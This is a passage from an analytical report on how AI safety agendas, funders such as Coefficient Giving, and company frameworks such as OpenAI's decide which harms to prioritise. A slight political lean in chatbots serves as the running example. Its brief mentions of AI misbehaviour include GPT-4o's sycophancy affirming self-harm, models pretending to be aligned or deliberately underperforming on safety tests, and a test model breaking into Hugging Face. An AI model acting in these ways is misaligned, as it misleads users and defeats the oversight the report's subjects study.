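| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Accidents that researchers can study by experiment | Not among the five problems | Not among the five problems | Supported, but left to others |
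| Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022 | Contribution to existential risk | Through value lock-in | Not among the eight hazards | Through eroded epistemics and enfeeblement |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Understanding and control of very capable AI | Partly, through research on models' values | Partly, through research on fooled raters | Not among the 21 areas |
| AI Security Institute | Severe and widespread harm, or threats to national security | Outside its focus as bias, possible as influence | Yes, in recent work | Yes |
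| 2026 Singapore Consensus | Broad agreement among contributors | Not among the seven policy areas | Yes | Yes |

Surveys that ask many experts to rank problems still need a rule, because the organizers have to decide what the experts should rate. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) ranked research areas by importance multiplied by tractability, judged by how far $10 million would reduce severe harms. The focus on severe harms makes it hard for a slight bias to score well, however many people it reaches. The survey also disadvantaged research that would take more than two years to produce results, as a study of slowly shifting opinions might.

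### Problems that somebody else will solve

After judging how bad a problem is, researchers often consider whether it will go away without their help. They drop it if they expect companies to fix it because it loses them customers, or if they expect it to shrink as models become more capable. A chatbot's repeated mistakes in sums meet both conditions, so a safety researcher can reasonably work on something else.

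Open Philanthropy used the capability half of this filter. It wanted "competent" violations, in which a model skillfully pursues a goal it shouldn't have, because it expected mistakes and misunderstandings to become rarer as models improved. The Singapore Consensus applied the commercial half inconsistently. It prioritized the reliability of AI agents even though it described unreliability as a leading obstacle to sales, which gives companies a strong reason to fix it.

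Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to replace such guesses with measurements. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They then used a statistical method, principal component analysis, to find the single scale on which the models differ most. This scale accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores, and each model's position on it became its "capabilities score". They compared the models' order on that scale with their order on each safety benchmark. The correlation could range from −100%, when one order is the reverse of the other, to 100%, when the two are identical, and they counted anything below 40% as low.

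| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
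| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

A higher score on a safety benchmark always means a safer model, so a negative correlation with capability means that more capable models tended to be less safe by that measure. More capable models knew more about morality, but they were also more sycophantic and knew more that would help somebody make a weapon. Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general capability. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such capability gains as progress on safety, and they advised researchers to pay less attention to problems that larger models will probably solve.

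By this measure, sycophancy and bias should stay on the agenda, because greater capability made sycophancy worse and did little to reduce bias. The measure counts against research on making models give answers that people prefer, which many laboratories regard as central to alignment.

The result depends heavily on the choice of test. BBQ also has questions in which the context makes the right answer clear, and scores on those had a 76.8% correlation with capability. The choice of test also mattered for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Of two common measures, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. A model can improve its Brier score just by getting more answers right, because the score combines calibration with accuracy. A researcher who looked only at the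 Brier score would conclude that larger models were solving calibration, when they were mostly just more accurate.

A high correlation also doesn't show that larger models will solve a problem completely, since they can score higher than smaller ones and still fall well short of what is safe. All these numbers come from models from 2024 or earlier, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral. They show how sycophancy varied between those models, but not whether a company that tried hard could remove it.

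### When users like the skew

None of the benchmarks in the table measures political lean, so its correlation with capability is unknown. The commercial half of the filter is easier to reason about, and it looks weak here. Companies fix faults that drive customers away. Users who share the chatbot's politics may find its answers sensible, and most others won't notice anything wrong, so hardly anyone complains.

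Approval ratings can even hide the skew. In Chatbot Arena, one of the tests that Ren and colleagues examined, people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Suppose a new model's share of the vote rises from 50% to 60%, with eight points from better answers and two from flattering the voters' opinions. The company sees only the ten-point gain. If it trains the next model to win more votes, it may strengthen the flattery too.

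Open Philanthropy's guide cites preliminary findings that training on human ratings can teach models to exploit the raters' biases and blind spots. The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes a real case from April 2025, when OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to detect excessive sycophancy in GPT-4o, which then affirmed some users' unhealthy behavior, including self-harm.

Companies chasing high ratings can't be the whole explanation for flattery, though, because Ren and colleagues found almost the same correlation, −65.6%, in base models, which haven't had the extra training that turns them into chat assistants. Companies also have some commercial reasons to avoid a political lean, since they sell to people of every party and don't want to be accused of propaganda, but those reasons apply mainly to a lean large enough to notice. The filter is therefore reasonable for errors that annoy users, but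 it is a poor reason to drop research on a slight skew that many of them enjoy.

### Other reasons a problem gets left out

Researchers also neglect problems for reasons other than triage. A problem may be hard to measure or publish on, it may require skills they don't have, or they may lack access to the models and conversations they would have to study.

These causes are difficult to separate because some of them are part of the triage rules. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat measurable benchmarks as a sign of tractability, so a problem without one ranks lower. Ren and colleagues point out that popular benchmarks then influence where effort and money go, which presumably produces more benchmarks of the same kind. The UK AI Security Institute tries to break this pattern for the problems it cares about most. Its *Alignment Project* includes a program, *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, for turning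 conceptual questions about alignment into measurable tasks. The institute's alignment team also hopes to restate gaps in current methods as well-defined problems in existing fields, such as theoretical computer science. That should bring in researchers with the right training, but the team's remit covers only autonomous systems that could cause egregious harm outside human control.

Access to company data matters most for studying effects on society, because the best evidence is in conversations that companies hold. Outsiders can sometimes work without it. The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes a study of posts on a public ChatGPT forum, where talk of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before journalists reported on it. That method works for harms that users notice and want to discuss, but it would probably miss a political lean that they haven't noticed.

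The UK institute doesn't focus on bias in decisions about people because the government decided that studying it was somebody else's job. Difficulty in measuring the bias or publishing on it can't explain the institute's focus. Discrim-Eval shows that the bias is measurable, and researchers can publish on it, since Roytburg and Miller found about as many ethics papers as safety papers at major conferences.

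Sycophancy was also measurable by 2024. The Singapore Consensus now lists it as a priority because of harm to vulnerable users, and the AI Security Institute published work on reducing it in April 2026. It seems to have gained attention as people connected it to suicides and other serious harm, as we would expect if problems were ranked by severity.

Nobody can point to a death caused by the chatbot's political lean, and researchers who put the same political questions to a model thousands of times still have no agreed neutral answer to compare the results with. Its low priority in harm triage and the difficulty of measuring it both discourage research on it, but the agendas alone can't show which matters more.

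## How do funders use the rankings, and where does the money go?

A funder uses a research agenda to describe the work it would like to support, but it funds a proposal only after a staff member has investigated and recommended it. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of AI safety, and most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving publishes enough about its methods to show how it gets from a broad concern about AI to a grant for a particular laboratory.

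### From a cause to a grant

Coefficient Giving starts by choosing a cause, such as pandemics or AI. Its *Cause Selection* describes a search for causes that are strong on some combination of importance, neglectedness and tractability. Staff keep a long list of candidates and begin with a shallow investigation, talking to a few experts and reading enough to form a first impression of all three criteria. If a cause still looks promising, they interview many more people, review the academic literature and sometimes make a few "learning grants" to see what there is to fund.

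The result is a tentative judgment about whether the cause offers enough good grants to justify hiring someone to find them, and it doesn't have to include a score. Coefficient Giving also holds off entering some areas if it can't find the right person to run them, so even a cause that ranks well may have to wait.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, considers the choice of programs the most important decision a philanthropist makes. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he compares a funder's programs to the streetlight under which it looks for its keys, because they determine whom it hires and which organizations it considers. Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015, when few people were thinking seriously about the risks of advanced AI. A proposal to measure a chatbot's political lean would therefore probably be reviewed by someone whose job is to prevent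 catastrophes.

Within a cause, grantmakers look for gaps. In 2025 Coefficient Giving's technical safety team looked for them partly by publishing a list of 21 research areas and inviting proposals. Coefficient Giving now puts more effort into deciding which organizations ought to exist, finding founders and helping them start. Its *Project Tailwind* is a public call for founders to take on critical AI safety problems that "no one owns". Staff have suggested, for example, a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialized outside auditors. Such a gap resembles neglectedness, but staff identify it by judging what the field lacks rather than by counting dollars already spent.

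Once a grantmaker has found a promising group, the investigation usually follows the steps in Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*:

1. The grantmaker talks to the group and writes a short case for senior staff.
2. If they agree, the grantmaker asks about the group's plans, what might go wrong and how it would use grants of different sizes. This typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the group's time.
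3. The grantmaker submits a longer case to a manager and senior leadership, who usually decide within a week or two.
4. An outside partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, carries out legal checks and pays the grant.
5. The grantmaker checks on progress, often every six months.

The question about different sizes comes closest to measuring marginal return. The answer shows what the group would do with a second million dollars that it couldn't do with the first. The decision in the third step matters most, since more than 99.5% of the grants that pass that step eventually receive their money.

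Certain senior staff can direct a small pool of money without the standard approval, and an older Open Philanthropy rule let program officers make up to 10% of their grants this way. Ordinary approvals have also become faster. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, and Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for him 12 days after their first conversation. An earlier Open Philanthropy process page allowed six to nine months or more for large or complicated projects. A grantmaker can judge Tsimerman and his plan in 12 days, but can hardly work out how much of the alignment problem the institute would solve.

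### A billion dollars a year

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The funder's largest AI safety grant, nearly equal to its total for 2024, is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. The funder's staff also recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies models that pretend to be aligned and ways to control untrusted models. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three years.

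Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments have grown about sixfold since 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the ranking formula unless something besides spending has changed. If these commitments were the field's whole budget, and each doubling of that budget produced the same amount of progress, a dollar would now do roughly a sixth as much good as it did then, unless the problem had become more important or more tractable.

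Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) explains that more capable models made it easier to run useful safety experiments. Coefficient Giving's leaders also think that transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, may arrive within a few years. They expect other donors to bring much more money and want organizations to be ready to use it. Because organizations need time to hire and plan, Coefficient Giving argues that money they receive now is worth more than money they receive in two years.

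These reasons are sensible, but none comes with a number that would justify a sixfold increase. Perhaps the earlier budget was too small because staff couldn't find and process enough good grants. The technical safety team's record supports this. The danger from AI presumably didn't triple in a year, but the team's giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, after it published a detailed request for proposals and changed how it approved grants under that request.

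### Too few people to give it away

Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on scaling up its impact. One rough estimate from March 2026 is that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time workers worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. If together they direct $1 billion a year, that averages $17 million to $33 million each. A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker recalls the organization regularly rejecting or delaying proposals that might well have deserved funding, because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

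A funder in this position has a reason to rank grants by good done per hour of staff time instead of per dollar. In an invented example, a $20 million grant to an established laboratory does 1 unit of good per million dollars and takes 100 hours to investigate. A $200,000 study of the chatbot's lean does 3 units per million and takes 40 hours, because no grantmaker knows the subject.

| | Laboratory | Study of the lean |
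|---|---|---|
| Cost | $20 million | $200,000 |
| Good done per $1 million | 1 unit | 3 units |
| Total good done | 20 units | 0.6 units |
| Staff time | 100 hours | 40 hours |
| Good done per hour | 0.2 units | 0.015 units |

The study does three times as much good per dollar as the laboratory, but the laboratory does about 13 times as much good per hour. A small project on an unfamiliar subject can therefore be passed over even when the usual formula ranks it higher.

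Coefficient Giving closed a call for proposals on AI governance partly to free staff to recruit founders, even though recruiting a founder takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. Berger argues that an organization that takes months to create may later be able to use much more money. This favors founders with plans to grow over applicants proposing a single study of a chatbot.

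One critic doubts that staff are as scarce as this suggests. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety funder, temporarily hires people who know the field, and after a month or two of investigation they direct millions of dollars on fairly common-sense grounds. If that works, Coefficient Giving could presumably do the same. Its staff reply that some organizations want money from other sources to avoid depending on one funder, some could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard, and some are waiting for somebody to investigate them. Only the last group clearly reflects a staff shortage, since the second is turned down because of the ranking.

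### Funders with other rules

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has run fairness and freedom tracks alongside its main one, so a proposal on biased hiring software, for example, doesn't have to outrank research on AI takeover. Lightcone Commons, a newer platform that grew partly out of work with the Survival and Flourishing funders, lets donors defer to evaluators they trust and split the cost of a grant. Donors keep control of their own money, so their beliefs affect funding through their choice of evaluators and projects.

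EA Funds, which pools donations from people in the effective altruism movement, mostly makes grants too small for the larger funders. In August 2026 it replaced its Long-Term Future Fund with the Transformative AI Fund. The old fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million and averaging about $43,000. The new one started with about $1 million and expects most grants to be below $150,000. It accepts applications from anyone, partly to find projects that no funder would have thought to request.

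That openness should help someone who wants to study the chatbot's lean, but the fund's priorities are less favorable. The fund concentrates on technical safety and governance to reduce global catastrophic risks. It will also consider "flourishing futures" (making the future go well, beyond just avoiding disaster) and digital sentience (whether AI systems might have experiences that matter morally), but it expects these to be a small minority of grants.

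Other funders start with a theme. The Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures think AI will be safer if more democracies help shape it. Astralis's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could do this.

Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations including Ford, Mellon, Mozilla and MacArthur, pledged $500 million over five years. It begins with the people AI affects, and the MacArthur Foundation says that discussions of AI too often leave out people's needs and interests. MacArthur lists the coalition's subjects as democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and the economy, and security. Biased hiring software fits this program easily. "Security" here includes automated decisions about credit and lending, as well as driverless cars.

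The foundations will give much of the $500 million through their own grant programs and put a smaller part in a shared fund. The shared fund awarded its first $8 million in May 2026, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Its $500,000 grants include one to the AI Now Institute for work on accountability for AI's effects on labor, climate and government, and one to the Center for Democracy and Technology for work on civil rights. Another $3 million supports AI Civics, a project led by the research institute Data & Society that will bring people together in libraries to discuss how their communities use AI.

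A $10 million open call followed in September. Humanity AI (2026) limited it to projects on education, labor or culture in which communities such as workers, artists or students set the goals. A laboratory that wanted to measure the chatbot's political lean would struggle to qualify. The call doesn't list democracy among its subjects, and no community is an obvious choice to lead the project because hardly any of the people affected know about the lean.

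The resilience program of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to the maker of ChatGPT, focuses on four areas: biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the program, explains in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it chose areas where "large, near-term risks and immediate impact" meet. By this standard, engineered pandemics and children's use of chatbots are both near-term concerns, although people who debate AI often assign them to opposite camps. OpenAI's early team thought that making AI benefit society depended mainly on solving the technical alignment problem, but Zaremba says that is only one part of what is needed.

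The program was finalizing more than $130 million in grants when Zaremba wrote. Taylor says in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expects to invest at least $1 billion over a year across all its programs, which include medical research, jobs and community projects. Part of this counts toward a longer-term $25 billion commitment to AI resilience and curing diseases. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), a separate program is giving $50 million to 163 local nonprofits to explore how AI can help their communities.

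Governments pay for both kinds of research, sometimes with private partners. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation and Amazon pledged up to $20 million over three years for research on fairness in AI. In 2023 the agency announced a $20 million program on the safety of machine learning systems, with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as partners. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project began in 2025 with £15 million. These programs are much smaller than what Coefficient Giving now commits in a year, but researchers can apply to them without a donor's backing.

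### What the totals leave out

| Funder | Year or period | Amount | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | $168 million | Technical AI safety, security and field-building | Committed |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | Same | Committed |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026 | Over $1 billion | Same | Expected |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2017 to 2026 | Just under $35 million | AI safety and other long-term causes | Granted |
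| Transformative AI Fund | 2026 | About $1 million | Mainly AI safety and governance | Seed money |
| Astralis and Macroscopic | 2026 | About $10 million | Middle powers and AI | Set aside for grants |
| Humanity AI | Five years from 2025 | $500 million | Democracy, education, culture, labor and security | Pledged |
| Humanity AI shared fund | May 2026 | $8 million | Same | Granted, included in the $500 million |
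| OpenAI Foundation | No end date given | $25 billion | AI resilience and curing diseases | Pledged |
| OpenAI Foundation resilience program | 2026 | Over $130 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and young people | Grants being finalized |
| OpenAI Foundation community program | 2026 | $50 million | 163 local nonprofits | Awarded |
| National Science Foundation and Amazon | Three years from 2019 | Up to $20 million | Fairness in AI | Pledged |
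| National Science Foundation and partners | 2023 | $20 million | Safety of machine learning systems | Pledged |
| UK Alignment Project | 2025 | £15 million | Alignment research | Pledged at launch |

Adding these rows or dividing one by another would be misleading. Humanity AI's pledge covers the arts and education, while Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure leaves out some of its other work, so the two aren't directly comparable, even though the pledge's average of $100 million a year is less than a third of that figure. Money committed in one year may also be spent later. If the $70 million for Redwood counts toward 2026, for example, Redwood will still spend some of it in later years.

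Sources can report different amounts for the same grantee. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, roughly half the amount Coefficient Giving describes. The $36 million could be one year of the same funding or a different grant. Public grant lists don't always settle such questions. Open Philanthropy explains in *Our process for publishing grant pages* that it keeps some grants private, for instance when publicity could endanger recipients or help their political opponents.

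Companies also announce support that isn't cash. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes a $1 billion commitment to protect essential services from cyberattacks, which includes training, technical support and subsidized access to OpenAI's products. The value of that access depends on the price the company sets. Thinking Machines Lab offers researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its model-training service, according to *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). By contrast, OpenAI's $2 million for research on AI and children leaves the researchers in control of their conclusions, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*.

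The table's largest omission is probably work that organizations pay for out of their ordinary budgets. It doesn't include what a university pays a professor to study fairness, what an AI company pays a hundred alignment researchers, or what an employer pays lawyers to check its hiring software. So the table can't show whether the world spends more on AI safety or on AI ethics, let alone whether spending on one displaces spending on the other.

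### How much the ranking explains

The ranking explains fairly well why Coefficient Giving entered AI safety in 2015. The possible harm was enormous and hardly any other philanthropists were working on it. The ranking explains much less about who received money after that, or how much. Coefficient Giving hasn't published a calculation showing why Resolution should receive $160 million rather than $80 million.

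Berger's letter describes a deliberate move away from marginal calculations. Coefficient Giving used to focus on equalizing marginal returns, so that an extra dollar would do about as much good in any of its funds. Berger now wants staff to take responsibility for whole problems, because many of the best grants went to organizations that didn't exist until a grantmaker found a founder. Those grants far exceeded the funder's minimum standard. In such cases the problem lacked a founder rather than money, and calculating the value of an extra dollar couldn't have identified one.

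Berger also warns that a funder that takes charge of a problem may start treating its grantees like subcontractors. A funder that judges each proposal on its returns can stay open to ideas it didn't have itself. For someone studying an unusual problem such as the chatbot's lean, this difference may matter more than any change in the formula.

Grantmakers find most grantees directly rather than through open applications, so whom they know also matters. Coefficient Giving made its first $250,000 grant to the program that became MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, in 2019, when some students connected with a Stanford existential risk group were running it as a side project. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80% of its former students work full-time in AI safety and security. An early grant can therefore influence who is available to propose later ones.

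Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that its grant investigators are often closely tied to grantees and other funders in their fields. Berger notes in the letter that his wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025, six years after the first grant. People also move between funders. The head of the OpenAI Foundation's medical research program came from Coefficient Giving, and the head of the Transformative AI Fund used to run AI grantmaking at Astralis. These ties don't show favoritism, and the policy requires investigators to disclose close relationships and sometimes withdraw from a decision. But the ties do give grantmakers better information about people they already know, which is an advantage when decisions take days.

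Beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive have changed what these networks look for. Berger spent most of his career at Coefficient Giving on global health and was initially skeptical that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He changed his mind as AI progress kept exceeding his expectations. Coefficient Giving now has a separate team that plans for transformative AI within a few years, while its other AI teams spread their work across different timelines. A grantmaker who expects transformative AI in three years has little reason to fund a ten-year study of how a chatbot changes its users' opinions, even if the study scores well on scope.

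Factors other than the rankings also affect how much money is available. Stan reports that Berger expects new AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Anthropic had done so by late November, according to Chen (2026) in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. Chen asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost, for example, 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that major donors such as Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn are heavily exposed to AI. If so, a fall in share prices could reduce safety budgets even if nobody changed their view of which problem matters most.

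Funders therefore seem to have used the formula to choose the field, while a few dozen people mostly choose the grants within it, using their own judgment and contacts. This leaves some room to fund work on value skew. Coefficient Giving staff say that AI character is one of the areas where they are developing a strategy, though so far it has no published budget. The term presumably means the values and dispositions that developers train into their models. Work on the chatbot's lean could fall within this area if a grantmaker concluded that small differences in a model's values matter and found somebody to lead the work.

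## Which harms do company safety frameworks and laws count as severe?

A funder can reconsider a rejected study the next year, but AI companies and lawmakers put their priorities in writing, and a company may have to delay a product because of them. The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test their models for and what they will do if a model has one. Most of these frameworks cover only very large harms, and California and New York have put severe-harm thresholds into law.

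OpenAI's framework includes explicit tests for which harms belong on its list. OpenAI has dropped persuasion, the harm on its original list most similar to value skew.

### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of the document. OpenAI defines "severe harm" in it as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. "Severe" here therefore covers scope as well as how badly each person suffers. OpenAI tracks a capability of its most advanced models only if the risk is:

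1. plausible, meaning that someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm;
2. measurable, meaning that OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm;
3. severe, meaning that at least one plausible scenario reaches the threshold;
4. net new, meaning that people couldn't bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021;
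5. instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once, or that nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

A capability has to meet all five criteria. Under the United Nations test for businesses, by contrast, a harm can be severe because of its scale, scope or irremediability alone.

OpenAI's framework counts three capabilities as potential sources of severe harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. It sets two levels for each, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without a human. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and also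 during development if the model is Critical. It has committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

OpenAI puts other capabilities on a second list, "Research Categories", which it studies but doesn't yet track. These include acting for long periods without human direction and deliberately doing badly on safety tests. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to this list even though they could cause enormous harm, partly because it can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

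OpenAI has some freedom in applying the tests. It tracks AI self-improvement because a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". The Critical level is concrete enough, as one sign would be several months in which models improve five times as fast as in 2024. Faster research doesn't kill anyone by itself, so OpenAI accepted an indirect path to severe harm here, which matters for judging its decision about persuasion.

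### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published as a beta in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI rated each risk low, medium, high or critical, and its policy was to release a model only if every rating was medium or lower once safeguards were in place. A critical rating for persuasion meant that a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own natural interest. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion, and a high rating would have blocked its release.

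Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion and the low and medium risk levels from its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said those levels had played no operational part in its preparedness work. It said it removed persuasion because the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI also believes that many of the problems persuasion raises need solutions across society rather than inside one company. It didn't explain how persuasion measured against each of the five tests.

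OpenAI now addresses persuasion through several other measures. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the Model Spec (OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on using OpenAI's products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. OpenAI also studies how its models affect users' emotional well-being, works to prevent bias in its products, and supports industry standards and state laws for labeling where digital content came from.

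Most of these measures target people who misuse ChatGPT. If nobody intended the chatbot's lean, investigators would have no culprit to find, and a label showing that an AI system wrote a text wouldn't tell readers which way the text leans. The work on bias comes closest to addressing an unintended lean. But unlike the 2023 framework, none of these measures sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would have to hold back a model.

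Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, found that experts disagreed about the change. Oren Etzioni thought it was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher who asked not to be named thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service, partly because developers can hardly test for it before release. Such a test is difficult because the company would have to let the model try to talk people into acting against their own interests.

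*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, objects to the removal and, more generally, to a framework that covers only risks that are already named and measurable. It also cites the old critical level for persuasion, which makes OpenAI's explanation look weaker. A model that could convince almost anyone to act against their interests could presumably convince a laboratory worker to hand over a pathogen, which would easily be severe enough. OpenAI's reasoning applies much better to ordinary propaganda, so the company could have dropped the lower levels for persuasion and kept the critical one.

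### Manipulation returns in a legal document

A year later, OpenAI listed a similar harm again in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which it wrote to comply with new laws. The framework covers four "systemic" risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI describes manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including election interference and coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion.

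The other three risks each have three tiers of capability, with examples, but manipulation has no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) added that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. So OpenAI now has to assess manipulation, but it still hasn't specified how manipulative a model would have to be for OpenAI to withhold it from the public.

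In August 2026 OpenAI seemed about to change the foundation of its safety framework too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, linked the decision to the possibility that OpenAI's coming Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and to a test in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* also reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework.

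OpenAI's own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was less definite. The company promised to "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards from training to release and better reflect future models. The announcement covered monitoring, alignment and security but didn't mention persuasion.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version by early December. It rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity on September 1, but its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 framework for the definition. Later that month, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described an unfinished framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, assessed the same three tracked categories as before. The next day, OpenAI's *Managing frontier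 AI risk* set out safeguards for research, staff use and public release. OpenAI has therefore changed its safeguards much more than its list of harms.

It may also have changed who watches for harms that aren't on the list. The Next Web's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had shut down the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work by subject. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Either way, the named leaders' areas match the tracked categories, so it isn't obvious who would propose a new category.

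### The chatbot's lean under the five tests

The chatbot's slight political lean doesn't fit neatly into OpenAI's framework, because OpenAI tracks capabilities, meaning what a model can do, and a lean is a tendency. That doesn't necessarily rule it out, since two of OpenAI's Research Categories include tendencies, one for models that underperform on tests and one for models that undermine their safeguards.

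A chatbot's political lean probably passes OpenAI's plausibility test, though weakly. OpenAI requires only that someone can identify a path to severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. A chatbot could nudge millions of voters and decide a close election, and the winner could then start a war or cancel a vaccination program. But every step depends on choices by many people, and a lean in the other direction might have prevented the same disaster.

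It is less clear whether the lean counts as measurable. A company can measure the lean itself fairly well by giving a model matched requests from the left and the right and comparing how well it handles them, which avoids having to agree on a neutral answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025. However, OpenAI's measurability criterion requires a measurement that closely tracks the potential for severe harm, and nobody knows what bias score would correspond to harm on the scale of a thousand deaths.

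OpenAI's definition of severe harm counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. It sets no minimum loss per person and doesn't require a single event. If a chatbot's bias led 500 million users to make decisions that cost them $400 each, the total would be $200 billion, enough to qualify. A chatbot that gave biased financial advice might conceivably do this. But political bias mainly damages people's judgment and the fairness of public debate, which doesn't qualify, however many people are affected, unless it leads to death, grave injury or economic damage.

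The fourth test, whether the harm is net new, could go either way. Newspapers, television channels and social media feeds influenced enormous audiences well before 2021, but they could not hold a private conversation with each person, in which the same lean affected advice about work, school and family as well as politics. OpenAI's definition lets a harm count as new because of its scale or cost, so a determined advocate could argue that the lean passes. A sceptic could reply that a slightly slanted answer has much the same effect as a slightly slanted article.

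The lean does worst on the last test. Its effects are gradual rather than instantaneous, and they usually aren't irremediable, since a company that notices the lean can retrain the model, and people can change their minds again. The lean would pass only if it became permanent, for example because later systems inherited it and then shaped laws or institutions that nobody could change. The worked example in which research on skew ranked above research on takeover depended on the same condition.

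An ordinary political lean in a model fails the tests of severity and irremediability, so OpenAI has a consistent reason not to track it. A permanent lean is harder to dismiss because it could do enormous damage without killing anyone, and OpenAI might no longer be able to correct it by the time researchers could show that it was permanent.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In contrast to OpenAI, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in specified high-stakes settings, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale". Google DeepMind gives no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage.

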